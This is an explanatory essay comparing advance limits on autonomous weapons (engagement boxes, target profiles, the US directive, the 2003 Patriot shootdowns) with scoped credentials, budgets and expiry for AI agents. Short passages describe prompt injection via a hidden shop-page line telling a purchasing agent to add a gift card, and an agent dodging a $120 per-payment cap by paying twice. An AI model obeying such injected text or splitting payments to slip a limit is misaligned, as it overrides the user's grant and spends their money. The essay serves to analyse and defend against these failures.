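# Limits set in advance for autonomous weapons and AI agents: engagement boxes, scoped permissions, budgets and expiring credentials

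## What the two kinds of limits are and why they are set in advance

Some machines act without a person approving each step, and their users set limits in advance on what the machines may do. A naval officer launches a missile programmed to attack warships in one area of sea for the next thirty minutes. A traveller tells a purchasing agent, a program that can browse shops and pay, to buy a suitcase for up to $120 from any of three shops before Friday. Without further approval, the missile's software chooses which ship to attack and when, and the agent chooses which suitcase to buy and from which shop.

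The missile is an autonomous weapon. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026), uses that term for a weapon that selects targets and applies force to them without human intervention after a person activates it. Such a weapon may be as simple as a mine and need not use AI. The purchasing program is an AI agent, meaning software that uses an AI model to take actions through tools such as files, websites and payment systems.

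### Why the decision comes first

The officer decides beforehand because a later decision may be impossible. An enemy may cut off contact between operator and missile by jamming the radio link, a condition known as denied communications. In other cases the action is too fast for a person to decide. The Phalanx gun on warships and the Patriot and Iron Dome batteries on land can find, track and fire at incoming missiles by themselves (Ekelhof, 2018, *Lifting the Fog of Targeting*). Some aircraft electronics release decoy flares at the first sign of jamming, and the crew only flicks a "consent" switch when the mission begins.

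Armed forces would make many targeting decisions in advance even if their communications never failed. Ekelhof writes that NATO's governing council approves broad sets of targets and attaches constraints before detailed planning starts. Commanders and their staffs then narrow the sets to a list, review it for legality, estimate the harm to civilians and match weapons to targets, all before anyone fires. Ekelhof excludes self-defence systems because an incoming missile leaves no time for such an elaborate process. For those systems, people have to make many of these decisions when they choose the settings at activation.

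The law of armed conflict is another reason to set limits in advance. It calls for human judgment about each attack, and the ICRC argues that people using an autonomous weapon can exercise that judgment only before they activate it. The user must therefore make sure that every strike the weapon might carry out would be lawful, anywhere in the area, at any time in the period, and whatever triggers it. The officer has to consider, for example, that a ship making 20 knots covers ten nautical miles in thirty minutes, so a hospital ship well outside the missile's area at launch could be in the middle of it when the missile attacks. In the ICRC's view, nobody can make such an assessment unless strict limits keep the number of possible outcomes small.

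The traveller's reasons are milder. The traveller may be asleep or at work, or may not want to answer questions about luggage, and an agent that asked before every click would leave the traveller with most of the work it was meant to save. But like the officer, the traveller has to approve a set of possible acts without knowing which will happen. The missile's user does not know which ship will trigger the strike, and the agent's user does not know which pages the agent will open or what it will buy. Zhou and Zhang (2026) observe in *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* that people usually give an agent a goal and the software chooses the steps as it gathers information, so its plan is often incomplete when it receives its authority.

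### The terms

An engagement box defines how long, where and against what class of target a weapon may attack without further approval. The missile's box is thirty minutes, one area of sea and the class "warships". Military writers list the same limits under other names. *A Human-Centric Framework* (Deveraux, 2026), a monograph for the US Army War College, proposes a checklist for staffs to complete before launch, covering flight paths, engagement areas and how long a weapon may run without human contact. Governments negotiating in Geneva have discussed a similar list.

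US policy already requires limits on time and place. Under the Department of Defense directive *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), an autonomous weapon must complete its engagements within a time frame and geographic area consistent with what its commander and operator intend. If it cannot, it must end the engagement or obtain further input from the operator. An earlier version of the directive limited only time. In a commentary for the think tank CNAS (2023), Paul Scharre concluded that the department can no longer field autonomous weapons without limits on both time and geography. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* still listed the requirement as policy in March 2026. According to *Defining Autonomy*, from the think tank CSIS, a presidential memorandum on June 5 ordered an update of the directive within 90 days, so the wording may have changed since.

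A target class is the kind of object a weapon may attack, described by features its sensors can measure. The ICRC uses the term "target profile" and gives as examples the shape, the radar or infrared signature and the speed of a type of military vehicle. The US directive distinguishes between a class and targets that a person has picked out. Its glossary treats a particular flotilla of enemy vessels as a "specific target group", but a particular model of tank as only a type. The missile counts as autonomous under the directive because it may attack any warship it finds. It would count as semi-autonomous if the officer had selected one flotilla. Lawyers dispute whether a class is specific enough. The law forbids weapons that nobody can direct at a "specific military objective", and SIPRI (2023), a peace research institute in Stockholm, reports that some readers interpret this phrase broadly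 enough to cover a class of targets, while others object.

For agents, the basic object is the credential, or token, which is data that proves to a service that its holder may do certain things. Its scope is the set of actions and resources it covers. Its expiry is the time at which that authority ends unless someone renews it. An allowlist names the permitted actions or destinations, and the system refuses everything else. A budget caps a quantity, such as money or the number of actions. A sandbox blocks a program from reaching files, networks or systems outside it. The purchasing agent might hold a payment credential that expires on Friday, with an allowlist of three shops and a budget of $120, and run in a sandbox that blocks access to the traveller's email. Engineers usually choose such settings by the principle of least privilege, which gives a program only the permissions its task needs.

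Zhou and Zhang distinguish a *grant* from an *approval*. A grant delegates part of the user's authority to the agent in advance, under stated conditions. An approval is an explicit confirmation, from the user or a reviewer, that permits a sensitive operation or widens the grant. Limits set in advance are part of the grant, and a good grant reduces the need for approvals. A grant must also be read narrowly, so permission to open a document does not include permission to send it to someone.

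Outsiders can exploit the grant through prompt injection, which means planting text in what the agent reads to make it follow their instructions. A shop's page might carry a hidden line telling purchasing agents to add a gift card to the order. Zhou and Zhang answer that a page may supply facts for a decision without gaining any authority over it, though software that keeps the two apart is hard to build. Weapons have a similar problem, because an enemy can feed them false inputs through spoofing and decoys. The directive's glossary lists both among the causes of failure.

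The main limits pair up as follows.

| Limit on a weapon | Counterpart for an agent | The missile | The purchasing agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | Expiry | Thirty minutes | Friday |
| Area | Resource scope or sandbox | One area of sea | Three shops |
| Target class | Permitted actions | Attacking warships | Buying a suitcase |
| Number of attacks | Budget | One, since the missile destroys itself | $120 |

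The table draws an analogy that still needs testing against real systems, and the two examples already differ in ways that weaken it. Ships can enter a sea area unannounced, whereas a list of shops changes only when someone edits it. The enemy is trying to defeat the missile, while the shops mostly want to make the sale. The traveller can also return a suitcase, but a missile strike cannot be undone. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) argues that tasks with irreversible effects need stricter safeguards than tasks a person can undo.

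Budgets also differ from the other rows because enforcing them requires a record of what the agent has already spent, whereas a time limit can be checked with a clock. If two $70 orders go out at the same moment and a program compares each with the full $120 cap, both pass and the agent spends $140. Zhou and Zhang's Bounded Agents system tracks history and budgets across a session, and they note that its guarantee assumes it checks requests one at a time.

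### Limits a machine can check and limits that need judgment

A simple device or program can test some limits, such as a clock time or a sum of money, but others require someone to interpret a situation. The missile's thirty-minute limit and sea area can be checked mechanically, provided that its clock and navigation are right. The "warship" limit is harder to classify, because software can test whether a radar signature matches a stored profile, but whether the ship is a lawful target depends on circumstances. The ICRC holds that nobody can reduce that assessment entirely to a formula.

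The ICRC addresses this difficulty by restricting targets to objects that are military objectives by nature, such as warships, military radars and missiles. Their legal status will probably stay the same between activation and strike, so a person can make the judgment once, at activation, with some hope that it will still hold half an hour later. A house, by contrast, becomes a military objective only through what people do with it, and it may lose that status when they leave.

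People are the hardest class. Deveraux quotes the philosopher Leonard Kahn, who says that no algorithm exists for determining whether someone is a combatant. Deveraux replies that a machine could look for typical signs: a weapon, an enemy uniform, or presence in enemy-held territory. This replaces a judgment with a checklist, which works only to the extent that both give the same answer, and it will go wrong for a soldier who is surrendering in uniform. Deveraux expects technology to deal with surrender eventually, and adds that commanders need not use such weapons against people on foot.

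The same distinction applies to the traveller's instructions, since "no more than $120" can be checked but "something sturdy" is a matter of judgment. Tomašev and colleagues grade tasks by how easily someone can verify the result and how subjective success is. A program can check a mathematical proof, so delegating one takes little trust, while a request for "a compelling logo" needs a person who keeps giving feedback. Developers do try to automate the judgment. One system in Zhou and Zhang's survey, Task Shield, tests whether each step contributes to the user's task. The survey treats this as a test of relevance, which does not by itself confer authority. Emptying the traveller's savings account, for example, might contribute to buying a suitcase even though the traveller never authorized it.

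### What enforces a limit

A checkable limit still needs something to enforce it. If the traveller only types "spend no more than $120" into the agent's instructions, the limit depends on the agent following them. If the bank issues a card number that declines any total above $120, an overspend fails however the agent interprets its instructions. This is external enforcement, meaning enforcement by something the limited system cannot alter.

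In its guidance on agent permissions, Microsoft warns companies against relying on prompts in place of hard authorization boundaries. It recommends that every tool and service recheck the agent's role and scope on each call, because a service that assumes another has already checked becomes the weakest link. Some designs never give the agent the credential. In one that Zhou and Zhang describe, a custodian program holds the credential and carries out only the exact operation the user approved.

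No outside party can enforce limits on a missile beyond radio contact the way a bank can refuse a payment, so its limits run on equipment it carries. Whether those limits are self-enforced depends on whether the part being restricted can change the part that restricts it. For example, a timer that shuts the missile down is external to the guidance software if the software cannot reset it, even though the missile carries both.

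A limit can be easy or hard to check regardless of who enforces it. A spending cap in a prompt is easy to check, but the agent has to enforce it on itself. A rule against ugly luggage takes judgment to check, but the traveller could still enforce it from outside the agent by having a friend look at the order before payment.

### Three ways for a limit to fail

A limit that is too loose permits harm. Microsoft describes a team that gives an agent a broad role for reading data because that is quick to set up. The agent's work then grows to include fixing the problems it finds, and the team gives it more power than intended. Access to email, files, a ticketing system and a code repository may each look harmless but together allow actions that nobody authorized as a whole. Temporary access becomes permanent if it has no expiry date. A weapon's engagement box is too loose if it is so large or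 lasts so long that it allows strikes the user never assessed.

A limit that is too tight blocks the task. As Deveraux reads US policy, a weapon that cannot finish its task within its parameters, and cannot reach an operator for new ones, must destroy itself or return to base. This burdens units with poor communications, even though Deveraux lists poor communications among the reasons to use such weapons. People may also respond to a tight limit by loosening it far too much. Microsoft reports that teams grant full administrator rights to get a stalled pilot project moving and never go back to reduce them.

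A system can also stay within a limit without serving the limit's purpose. Tomašev and colleagues describe a similar problem in AI training, called reward hacking or specification gaming, in which a system exploits loopholes in the measure its designers gave it and scores well in ways that subvert what they wanted. A purchasing agent barred from any single payment above $120 could buy a $200 suitcase in two payments of $100. Outsiders can exploit a limit too. If an enemy tows a barge with radar reflectors into the missile's area, the barge may match the missile's profile of a warship, and the missile may sink it without breaking its limits on time, place or target.

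## A missile that searches an assigned area for a class of target

The US Navy once had a missile much like the one in the officer's example, the Tomahawk anti-ship missile, which it built in the 1980s to hit ships beyond the horizon. A ship that far away could move before the missile arrived, so the missile had to search for it.

According to Deveraux, the crew fired the missile to an enemy ship's estimated position. On arrival, the missile switched on its radar and searched the waters the ship could have reached by then. It attacked whatever it identified as a target, without further input from the crew. A missile that found no target could not be reused. The Navy never fired one at an enemy and withdrew the type in the 1990s. Deveraux attributes the general failure of such weapons in those years largely to cost. Commanders hesitated to use an expensive missile unless they knew where the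 target was, and if they knew that, they had little need for a missile that searches.

The crew of an Israeli Harpy gives it an area to search and the kinds of radar signal to look for. It flies a search pattern over the area until it detects a matching signal, then dives into the transmitter. Scharre and Horowitz (2015), in *An Introduction to Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, put its range at 500 km and its top speed at 185 km/h, so it can search for at least 2.7 hours. If no radar transmits, the Harpy destroys itself at the end of its flight.

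Brimstone is a British missile that aircraft fire at armoured vehicles. In one mode, the crew programs a box on the ground, and the missile cannot attack a target until it reaches that box, so it can pass safely over friendly troops. Inside the box, it compares radar returns with the stored features of armoured vehicles and attacks a match. If it finds none, it destroys itself.

Scharre and Horowitz point out that the sensor and algorithm in a searching weapon may be no more sophisticated than those in an ordinary homing missile, which may also recognise only a class of object. The searching weapon differs because it can fly for longer and cover more ground. The American HARM missile also homes in on radars, but it stays in the air for only about four and a half minutes, so a crew has to fire it at a radar they already know about or it will probably find nothing. Deveraux describes an even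 more limited weapon, an artillery shell called Sense and Destroy Armor that US forces used in Iraq in 2003. Each shell released two submunitions, which scanned a circle about 150 metres across as they fell. The circle was so small that any vehicle they hit was very likely one the gunners meant to hit.

Whether a Brimstone crew chooses specific targets or only a class of target depends on how it uses the missile. A crew that has seen a column of tanks and draws the box tightly around it has chosen a specific group of targets. Another crew could use the same missile with identical settings and draw the same box around a valley where tanks might be, but it would have chosen only a class.

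### What the missile can check

An onboard clock can enforce the time limit without any outside signal. Fuel sets a second time limit that no programming error can extend. But the clock starts at launch, and the danger depends on how old the crew's information is. If the crew's last sighting of the warship was forty minutes old at launch, a missile that obeys a thirty-minute limit may still be searching seventy minutes after that sighting.

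The area limit depends on accurate navigation. Guided weapons navigate by satellite signals, by comparing the ground below with a stored map, or by the stars. Map-matching is little use over open sea, and an enemy can counterfeit satellite signals. The missile's software can detect jamming because the signal is lost, but a good counterfeit gives no such warning. The missile can then be outside the box while its calculated position is inside. If the box is a circle with a radius of 18.5 km and the enemy shifts the calculated position by 5 km, about a sixth of the water the missile searches lies outside the area the officer approved. The missile would register no violation unless a second navigation method gave a different position.

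The class limit requires a sensor match, but a match doesn't make an object a lawful target. An enemy frigate and a neutral country's frigate may come from the same shipyard, and an armoured ambulance may have the same hull as a troop carrier. Deveraux suggests that a weapon watching an enemy supply road might attack when it detects three or more vehicles together, or a bulk fuel carrier. A machine can count vehicles, but three lorries carrying flour would also meet the first condition.

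Even when a weapon matches a target correctly, the attack can be unlawful if the expected harm to nearby civilians would be excessive compared with the military advantage. In the Lieber Institute's *Addressing Uncertainty in the Use of Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2025), law professor Charles Trumbull describes a weapon that circles over 100 square miles for 24 hours, looking for tanks. It may find a tank in an open field where fighting is under way, or the same tank driving through a town. The tank is a correct match in either place, and the commander who launched the weapon doesn't know in advance where the weapon will find it.

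Lawyers disagree about how much of this the commander can settle before launch. Those who plan or decide on an attack must do everything feasible to verify that the target is a military objective. Sari (2026), in *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems*, takes the ICRC to mean that users must complete this verification before activation, and argues that they can't. On this analysis, verification has four elements: gathering information, assessing its reliability, judging the object's legal character and picking out the particular object. Nobody can pick out the object before the weapon has found it, so the duty continues after launch. The assessment of excessive harm can't be completed before launch either, because it presupposes a verified target.

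If Sari is right, part of the verification has to happen aboard a missile that is out of contact, and a tighter engagement box can reduce that part but not eliminate it. The ICRC's position is simpler to apply, and it is most convincing where almost anything that could match the target profile belongs to the enemy. This is true for some stretches of sea and some kinds of radar, but for few roads.

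### Decoys and silent radars

Enemies can work out the class description and adapt their equipment to avoid matching it. The Harpy detects radar transmissions, so a radar that is switched off doesn't match, but it also can't guide the defenders' own missiles. Defenders might switch their radars off for five minutes to avoid a HARM, but they may have to keep them off for hours to avoid a Harpy. A Harpy can therefore help suppress air defenses even if it never attacks anything.

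The defenders can also leave the real radar off and switch on a cheap transmitter that imitates it. Each successful decoy uses up a Harpy, because the weapon destroys itself in the attack. If the defenders put the transmitter beside a clinic, the Harpy may strike there without breaking any limit on time, area or class of target. The defenders would be breaking the law by putting it there, but the patients would still be in danger.

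Designers respond by making the profile harder to imitate. Scharre and Horowitz mention seekers that combine several kinds of sensor, so that a dummy tank, for example, would need the right heat as well as the right radar return. But each added condition gives the enemy another feature to hide. A real tank under an insulating cover would fail the heat test, and the missile would fly past it. If designers loosen the profile to catch disguised tanks, more vehicles that are not legitimate targets will match it too.

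This trade-off gets worse with less distinctive targets. Deveraux proposes that weapons could find command posts by looking for tents with heavy radio emissions. A relief agency's field hospital may have both, and a headquarters can move its antennas well away from its tents. Deveraux concedes that such targets have less distinct signatures than air-defence radars, but thinks they are distinctive enough for a weapon to find.

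The US Department of Defense directive on autonomous weapons calls for testing that gives confidence a weapon will work against "adaptive adversaries taking realistic and practicable countermeasures". Testers can try known countermeasures, but new ones may not appear until a war. Target profiles can also fail without any deception, as when Patriot batteries misclassified friendly aircraft in 2003.

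### How the size of the box changes the number of mistakes

A larger box contains more objects that the missile might mistake for its target. This example uses invented numbers to show how fast the risk can grow.

Suppose a patrol aircraft sees a warship and then loses it. The ship can make 20 knots, or about 37 km/h. After 30 minutes it could be anywhere within 18.5 km of the sighting, a circle of about 1,078 km². After 60 minutes the circle covers about 4,310 km², because doubling the time doubles the radius and quadruples the area. Suppose also that there are 0.005 civilian ships per square kilometre, or one for every 200 km², and that the missile has a 2% chance of mistaking each one for a warship. If it examined every ship in the circle, the expected number of mistakes would be

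*m* = π(*vt*)² × *d* × *p*

where *v* is the warship's speed, *t* the time since the sighting, *d* the density of civilian ships and *p* the chance of mistaking each. This gives 1,078 × 0.005 × 0.02, or about 0.11, after 30 minutes, and about 0.43 after 60.

But the missile can hit only one ship, and it may reach the warship first. These estimates assume that civilian ships are scattered at random, that the missile examines ships in random order, and that it always recognises the warship when it reaches it. If the warship is in the box, the chance of hitting a civilian ship is 1 − (1 − e^(−*m*))/*m*, or about 5% for the 30-minute circle and 19% for the 60-minute circle. If the box contains no warship to end the search, the chance rises to 1 − e^(−*m*), or about 10% and 35%.

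An officer worried by the 19% might launch after 60 minutes but restrict the missile to the smaller circle. If the warship is equally likely to be anywhere in the larger circle, the smaller one has a 25% chance of containing it.

| Time since sighting | Area searched | Expected mistakes if every ship is examined | Chance of hitting the warship | Chance of hitting a civilian ship |
|---|---|---|---|---|
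| 30 minutes | 1,078 km² | 0.11 | 95% | 5% |
| 60 minutes | 4,310 km² | 0.43 | 81% | 19% |
| 60 minutes | 1,078 km² | 0.11 | 24% | 9% |

The smaller box roughly halves the danger to civilian ships in a single launch, but it also makes the missile much less likely to hit the warship. Over many such attacks, the missile would hit about 0.38 civilian ships for each warship with the smaller box, compared with 0.23 with the larger one. This is because the smaller box usually contains no warship, so civilian ships are all the missile can find. A commander who kept launching missiles until one sank a warship could therefore do more harm with the smaller box.

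Better information lets the officer shrink the box and still be certain that the warship is inside. If the officer learns that it went into the north-east quarter of the larger circle, the box need cover only that quarter, which is the same 1,078 km², and the chances return to those in the first row of the table. Shrinking the box on a guess can exclude the warship. If it fled in a straight line at full speed, it is on the rim of the larger circle, and a smaller circle around the old sighting will miss it.

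Loosening the target profile, perhaps to catch disguised warships, also increases the expected number of mistakes. Under the formula, raising the error rate from 2% to 6% adds as many expected mistakes as extending the search from 30 minutes to 52. Real shipping isn't spread evenly, so a small box across a shipping lane may hold more civilian ships than a large one beside it.

This problem seems to have stopped one American project, the Low Cost Autonomous Attack Submunition, a small flying weapon meant to search for vehicles with a laser sensor. Deveraux quotes Robert Work, a former deputy secretary of defense, who writes that it passed its tests but never entered service. Work says the department's leaders thought the risk of hitting the wrong target was too high, especially as the search area grew or the mission lasted longer.

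A commander can also choose limits that avoid the most likely mistakes. In the Lieber Institute article, Trumbull imagines a weapon that recognises 99% of enemy armoured vehicles but also mistakes one in ten school buses for an armoured vehicle. Where buses are common, most of its matches could still be buses. If it examined one armoured vehicle and twenty buses, it would on average match about one vehicle and two buses. Trumbull suggests launching at night, when children are unlikely to be aboard, and programming the weapon to stay at least 500 feet from schools, where the buses are probably parked. A smaller warhead would reduce the harm around a correctly identified vehicle.

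These limits keep the weapon away from situations in which its sensor misidentifies targets, but they don't improve the sensor. They therefore depend on the commander knowing what those situations are. In a war, for example, authorities may use school buses to evacuate a town, and may well do so at night.

### What the US directive requires

The US directive does not set the size of an engagement box. The limits on time and area are whatever the commander and operator intend, and testing must give "sufficient confidence" that a weapon will keep to them and to other relevant environmental and operational constraints. Scharre (2023), in *DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy*, notes that the directive's previous version said "ensure", a stronger requirement.

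The rule therefore mainly concerns whether the weapon keeps to its limits, and it sets no maximum time or area. A commander who intended a missile to search an entire sea for a day could satisfy this paragraph with a weapon that reliably did so. Other rules would still apply, including the law of armed conflict and the directive's requirement for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

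A missile beyond radio contact can't get further input from an operator, so if it can't finish within its limits, it must end the engagement. The directive doesn't specify how. Deveraux reads it as requiring the weapon to destroy itself or return to base, which goes further than the wording. How the engagement ends matters at sea, because a missile that only stops searching will still come down somewhere with its warhead.

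The directive controls the target class more indirectly. A new autonomous weapon generally needs approval from three senior officials before formal development, and again before it enters service. It must go through both reviews again if its intended targets, operating environment or expected enemy countermeasures change so much that the original approval no longer covers it. The military couldn't give a Harpy-like weapon approved for hunting radars a new profile for trucks without repeating the reviews. Weapons that attack only targets or target groups a person has selected are exempt, so to determine whether Brimstone needs review, the Pentagon has to decide which of the two crews described above represents its intended use.

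This wording may change. The June memorandum ordered an update of the directive and also requires a review every year, according to a legal summary on Mondaq. Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* describes the task as a rewrite and says an earlier Pentagon order had implied a reassessment of previous restraints. The update was still pending in late July, when *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) argued for a modest one. The 90-day deadline passed on September 3, and no revised text appears to have been published since, so the January 2023 version remains the best guide to the rule.

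### Deveraux's proposal for commanders

The directive tells developers how to get a weapon approved but gives commanders little help in deciding when to launch one. By Deveraux's count, it uses the word "appropriate" nearly two dozen times. Deveraux published a proposal in January 2026, before the memorandum, to replace this vague language with requirements in four areas: certification, authority, restrictions and accountability.

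Certification means training people specifically for these weapons. One organisation would be responsible for the doctrine, and operators would earn a formal qualification through classroom work and simulated missions. The Army already uses this kind of training for the observers who direct artillery and air strikes. For the missile in the example, a certified planner ought to know that doubling the search time quadruples the area a ship could be in.

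Authority means deciding who may order a launch. Deveraux wants policy to state that a trained and certified staff exercises the appropriate human judgment when it plans a lawful attack. Commanders of large formations would control the most controversial weapons, such as those sent deep into enemy territory, and brigades or even battalions could authorize the use of the others. Deveraux warns against reserving every decision for the secretary of war or a regional commander, because that would make a tactical weapon too hard to use.

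The restrictions include general prohibitions, perhaps on attacking people or wheeled vehicles that look civilian. Deveraux prefers a short list of forbidden uses to a short list of permitted targets and leaves most limits to the staff planning each mission. In one hypothetical attack, a headquarters watches some areas with its own surveillance and assigns others to searching weapons. The headquarters confines the weapons to places where it suspects the enemy is and may limit their search to the hours when friendly aircraft are most exposed. Staffs would also adjust the permitted targets for each phase of an operation, as they already do for artillery.

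It is sensible to let the people planning an attack draw the box, because they know more about the ground than the people who write national policy. The weakness is that they also want the attack to succeed. Deveraux accepts lower certainty about targets when a unit is being overrun or a mission is close to failing, which is also when a staff has the least time to work out what else is inside the box.

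Accountability would come from investigating attacks that go wrong and sharing the lessons, possibly through a database like the one the department keeps for aviation accidents. Commanders would answer for their decision to launch, though an error wouldn't automatically end a career. But an investigation can start only if somebody notices that the weapon hit the wrong thing. Deveraux acknowledges that many strikes in the hypothetical attack would probably go unobserved, and that the headquarters might struggle to assess the damage in time. Deveraux suggests sending surveillance afterwards and digitally tracking every weapon launched. Tracking can show which missiles never came back, but somebody would still have to find the wreckage to learn what each one hit.

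## The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

A US Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado jet during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Investigators had the wreckage, the flight recorder and witness statements, so they could reconstruct in detail how the weapon attacked the wrong target without breaking its rules.

A Patriot battery consists of a radar, a control station and several missile launchers. It waits for targets to fly into its radar's view, whereas a Harpy searches for them. Its job in Iraq was to stop ballistic missiles, according to the Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the Pentagon. It had no assigned role against aircraft, though it could defend itself against anti-radiation missiles, which home in on radars as the HARM does. Its assigned target class therefore contained only missiles, but the battery's computer sorted objects by how they flew and whether they answered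 a radio challenge, so it could misclassify a friendly jet.

### The Tornado

At 2:48 a.m. local time on 23 March, Flight Lieutenants Kevin Main and David Rhys Williams were returning to Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait from a mission over Iraq. They had just begun their descent, at about 18,000 feet, when a Patriot missile hit their Tornado and killed them. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the findings of the Royal Air Force board of inquiry.

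The battery's computer recognised anti-radiation missiles by their flight profile and other features. Its criteria were very broad because they covered the many types available worldwide, and the Tornado met them as it started down towards its base.

One of those features was the lack of a reply to an "identification friend or foe" (IFF) signal. The battery sends a coded radio challenge, and a friendly aircraft's transponder answers automatically. The Tornado's transponder had a fault, most likely in its power supply, and the cockpit gave no warning. The battery could send the encrypted challenge, but nobody had loaded the codes for a simpler, unencrypted one that all coalition aircraft used. The board counted the missing codes as a contributory factor, but they may not have mattered on this flight, because a transponder without power would have answered neither challenge.

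The crew also had little outside information. Their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they reached their headquarters through a radio relay with a neighbouring battery. The board thought a fuller picture of the airspace would have made the crew more likely to recognise the Tornado as friendly.

The crew saw a symbol for an anti-radiation missile coming straight at them. The rules of engagement allowed them to fire in self-defence, and they had about one minute to decide. The Army had trained them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. They fired. The board found that if they had waited, the Tornado's flight path would have changed and the computer would probably have reclassified it.

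### Why nobody had narrowed the criteria

The board concluded that the criteria for the target class "should have been much tauter", to match the missiles Iraq was known to have. It also faulted the self-defence rule, which didn't stop a crew from firing at a friendly aircraft once the computer had labelled it a missile.

The Army had already seen Patriot's software misclassify objects in operational tests, according to *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007). Hawley, an Army psychologist who studied the shootdowns, writes that developers never fully fixed this and that the information didn't reach operator training. Patriot's apparent success against Iraqi Scud missiles in the 1991 Gulf War had made the problem seem less urgent, but a congressional investigation later concluded that Patriots had stopped no more than four of 47 Scuds, according to MIT Technology Review's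 *Preventing "Fratricide"* (2005).

Jeffrey Ding (2024), in *Machine Failing*, blames the way the Pentagon buys software. The contractor, Raytheon, built upgrades to meet fixed requirements, and soldiers tried them only near the end, when it was too late to change the basic design. Ding argues that earlier feedback could have shown the designers that the criteria needed to be adaptable to local threats.

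The information needed to set sensible criteria for Kuwait was also scattered. The software held a worldwide catalogue of missiles, intelligence staff knew which ones Iraq might have, and air planners knew where returning jets would descend. But the planners wrote their procedures without taking account of the Patriots' positions, and no one seems to have been responsible for combining the information.

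The mismatch mattered because so many friendly aircraft were flying, and each was another chance for error, as extra objects are in a larger engagement box. The Defense Science Board counted about 41,000 coalition flights during the 30-day campaign, and only nine engagements of Iraqi ballistic missiles. Patriots wrongly shot down two aircraft. That was only one for every 20,500 flights, but it was 18% of the eleven US Patriot engagements. If Patriots had engaged 900 Iraqi missiles and made the same two mistakes, the share would have been about 0.2%.

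### The F-16 and the F/A-18

On 24 March a Patriot radar locked onto a US Air Force F-16 about 30 miles south of Najaf. The pilot fired a HARM that damaged the radar but hurt no one, according to Fox News' *F-16 Fires on Patriot Missile Battery*. The pilot had mistaken the battery for an enemy one. Other pilots were also wary of the Patriots. One F-16 pilot said afterwards, "That's one radar they can't target us with any more," according to Benjamin Lambeth's history of the air war, *The Unseen War*, as quoted on the website Trench Art.

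*Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) describes a decision to keep Patriot launchers on standby as a safeguard after the Tornado was lost, apparently because commanders wanted a "second look" before anything fired. The computer could stay in automatic mode, but no missile would launch until someone returned a launcher to ready.

On 2 April, Lieutenant Nathan White was flying a US Navy F/A-18 near Karbala in central Iraq, on his way back to the carrier Kitty Hawk. A Patriot battery reported his jet as an incoming missile to its command centre, which also labelled it a missile. Seconds later another battery, closer to the front, also reported a missile, which it judged to be heading for itself and the troops it was defending. Each report made the operators "increasingly confident that they were all detecting the same hostile missile", according to the military findings in The Washington Post's *Investigation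 Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004).

The published findings didn't explain the mistake. Hawley attributes it to radar interference and says there was no ballistic missile. Ding writes that when Patriot radars stood close together and followed the same aircraft, their pulses could produce false missile trajectories, or "ghost tracks". If that happened here, the agreement between the batteries was weak evidence of a missile, because the same interference could have misled both.

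The officer directing the engagement at the command centre then gave the order, "Bring your launchers to ready." By Hawley's account, the officer only wanted to prepare to fire, and either didn't know or had forgotten that the batteries were still in automatic mode. In that mode, returning a launcher to ready was enough to fire it. The battery launched two missiles, and their seekers found the F/A-18 while searching for a ballistic missile. According to NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown*, White saw the launch and tried to evade, but the missiles destroyed the jet in less than ten seconds and killed him.

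Standby failed because it changed neither the classification nor the automatic mode. It added a human step, but a single order covered both preparing to fire and firing. Stricter criteria for anti-radiation missiles wouldn't have saved White either, because the computer had classified the false track as a ballistic missile.

The Army later replaced the standby practice with a setting called Weapon Safe, which requires operators to consent explicitly to each engagement (*Not by widgets alone*, Armed Forces Journal, 2011).

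### What the inquiries blamed

The inquiries gave different reasons for the Tornado's misclassification. The RAF board blamed both the broad criteria and the faulty transponder. *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (American Forces Press Service, 2004) reports that US Central Command blamed the transponder. The Defense Science Board found that the encrypted identification system had performed very poorly throughout the war, as it had in training exercises, and was puzzled that nobody had properly fixed the problem. These explanations are compatible, because the criteria were so broad that only a working transponder distinguished a descending Tornado from a missile, and the Army had reason to know that identification signals often failed.

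The RAF board found that the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado was fully qualified but had trained mainly on generic threats, not on Iraqi ones or false alarms. The US Army's board of inquiry was harsher. Its classified report, as quoted by Hawley, criticised "rote drills" and called Patriot "too lethal" for crews with such limited training. BBC News' *RAF Iraq deaths were 'avoidable'* (2006) reported that a British coroner also found the crew's training inadequate and criticised the placing of the battery so close to a busy flight path.

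Central Command found no negligence in the Tornado case and took no disciplinary action over either aircraft. An Army board did recommend reprimanding the officer at the command centre for failing to abort the missiles that hit White, but Hawley thought this unfair because the crews had done what the Army trained them to do.

The Defense Science Board also criticised the operating mode. Patriot's procedures were "largely automatic", which suited a heavy missile attack but not a campaign with thousands of friendly flights for every enemy missile. In automatic mode, the system fires unless an operator stops it, whereas in semi-automatic mode it fires only if an operator authorises the shot. According to Hawley, the Army carried the automatic mode over from Safeguard, a system built to intercept nuclear missiles at the edge of space, where there was far less to confuse with a target than in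 the crowded airspace where Patriot operated.

The mode explains the F/A-18 shootdown better than the Tornado one. According to the RAF summary, the Patriot crew decided to fire on the Tornado, so requiring their approval would have changed little.

### Whether a human in the loop would have helped

The Defense Science Board recommended more operator involvement and control. This could prevent a launch like the one that killed White, where a person gave an order without realising it would fire a missile. But the people who shot down the Tornado did decide to fire, largely on the computer's evidence. The computer had labelled the object with a missile symbol. The missing radio reply seemed to confirm this, but the computer had already used the missing reply to choose the symbol.

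Hawley argues that the military often satisfied its requirement for "positive human control" with little more than "a warm body" at the control station. Operators find it hard to stay alert when they watch a system for hours and nothing unusual happens, and then they may have only a minute to work out whether the system is wrong. Ding doubts that more experienced crews would have made the Patriot much safer, because they would also have lacked the time and information to overrule its classification.

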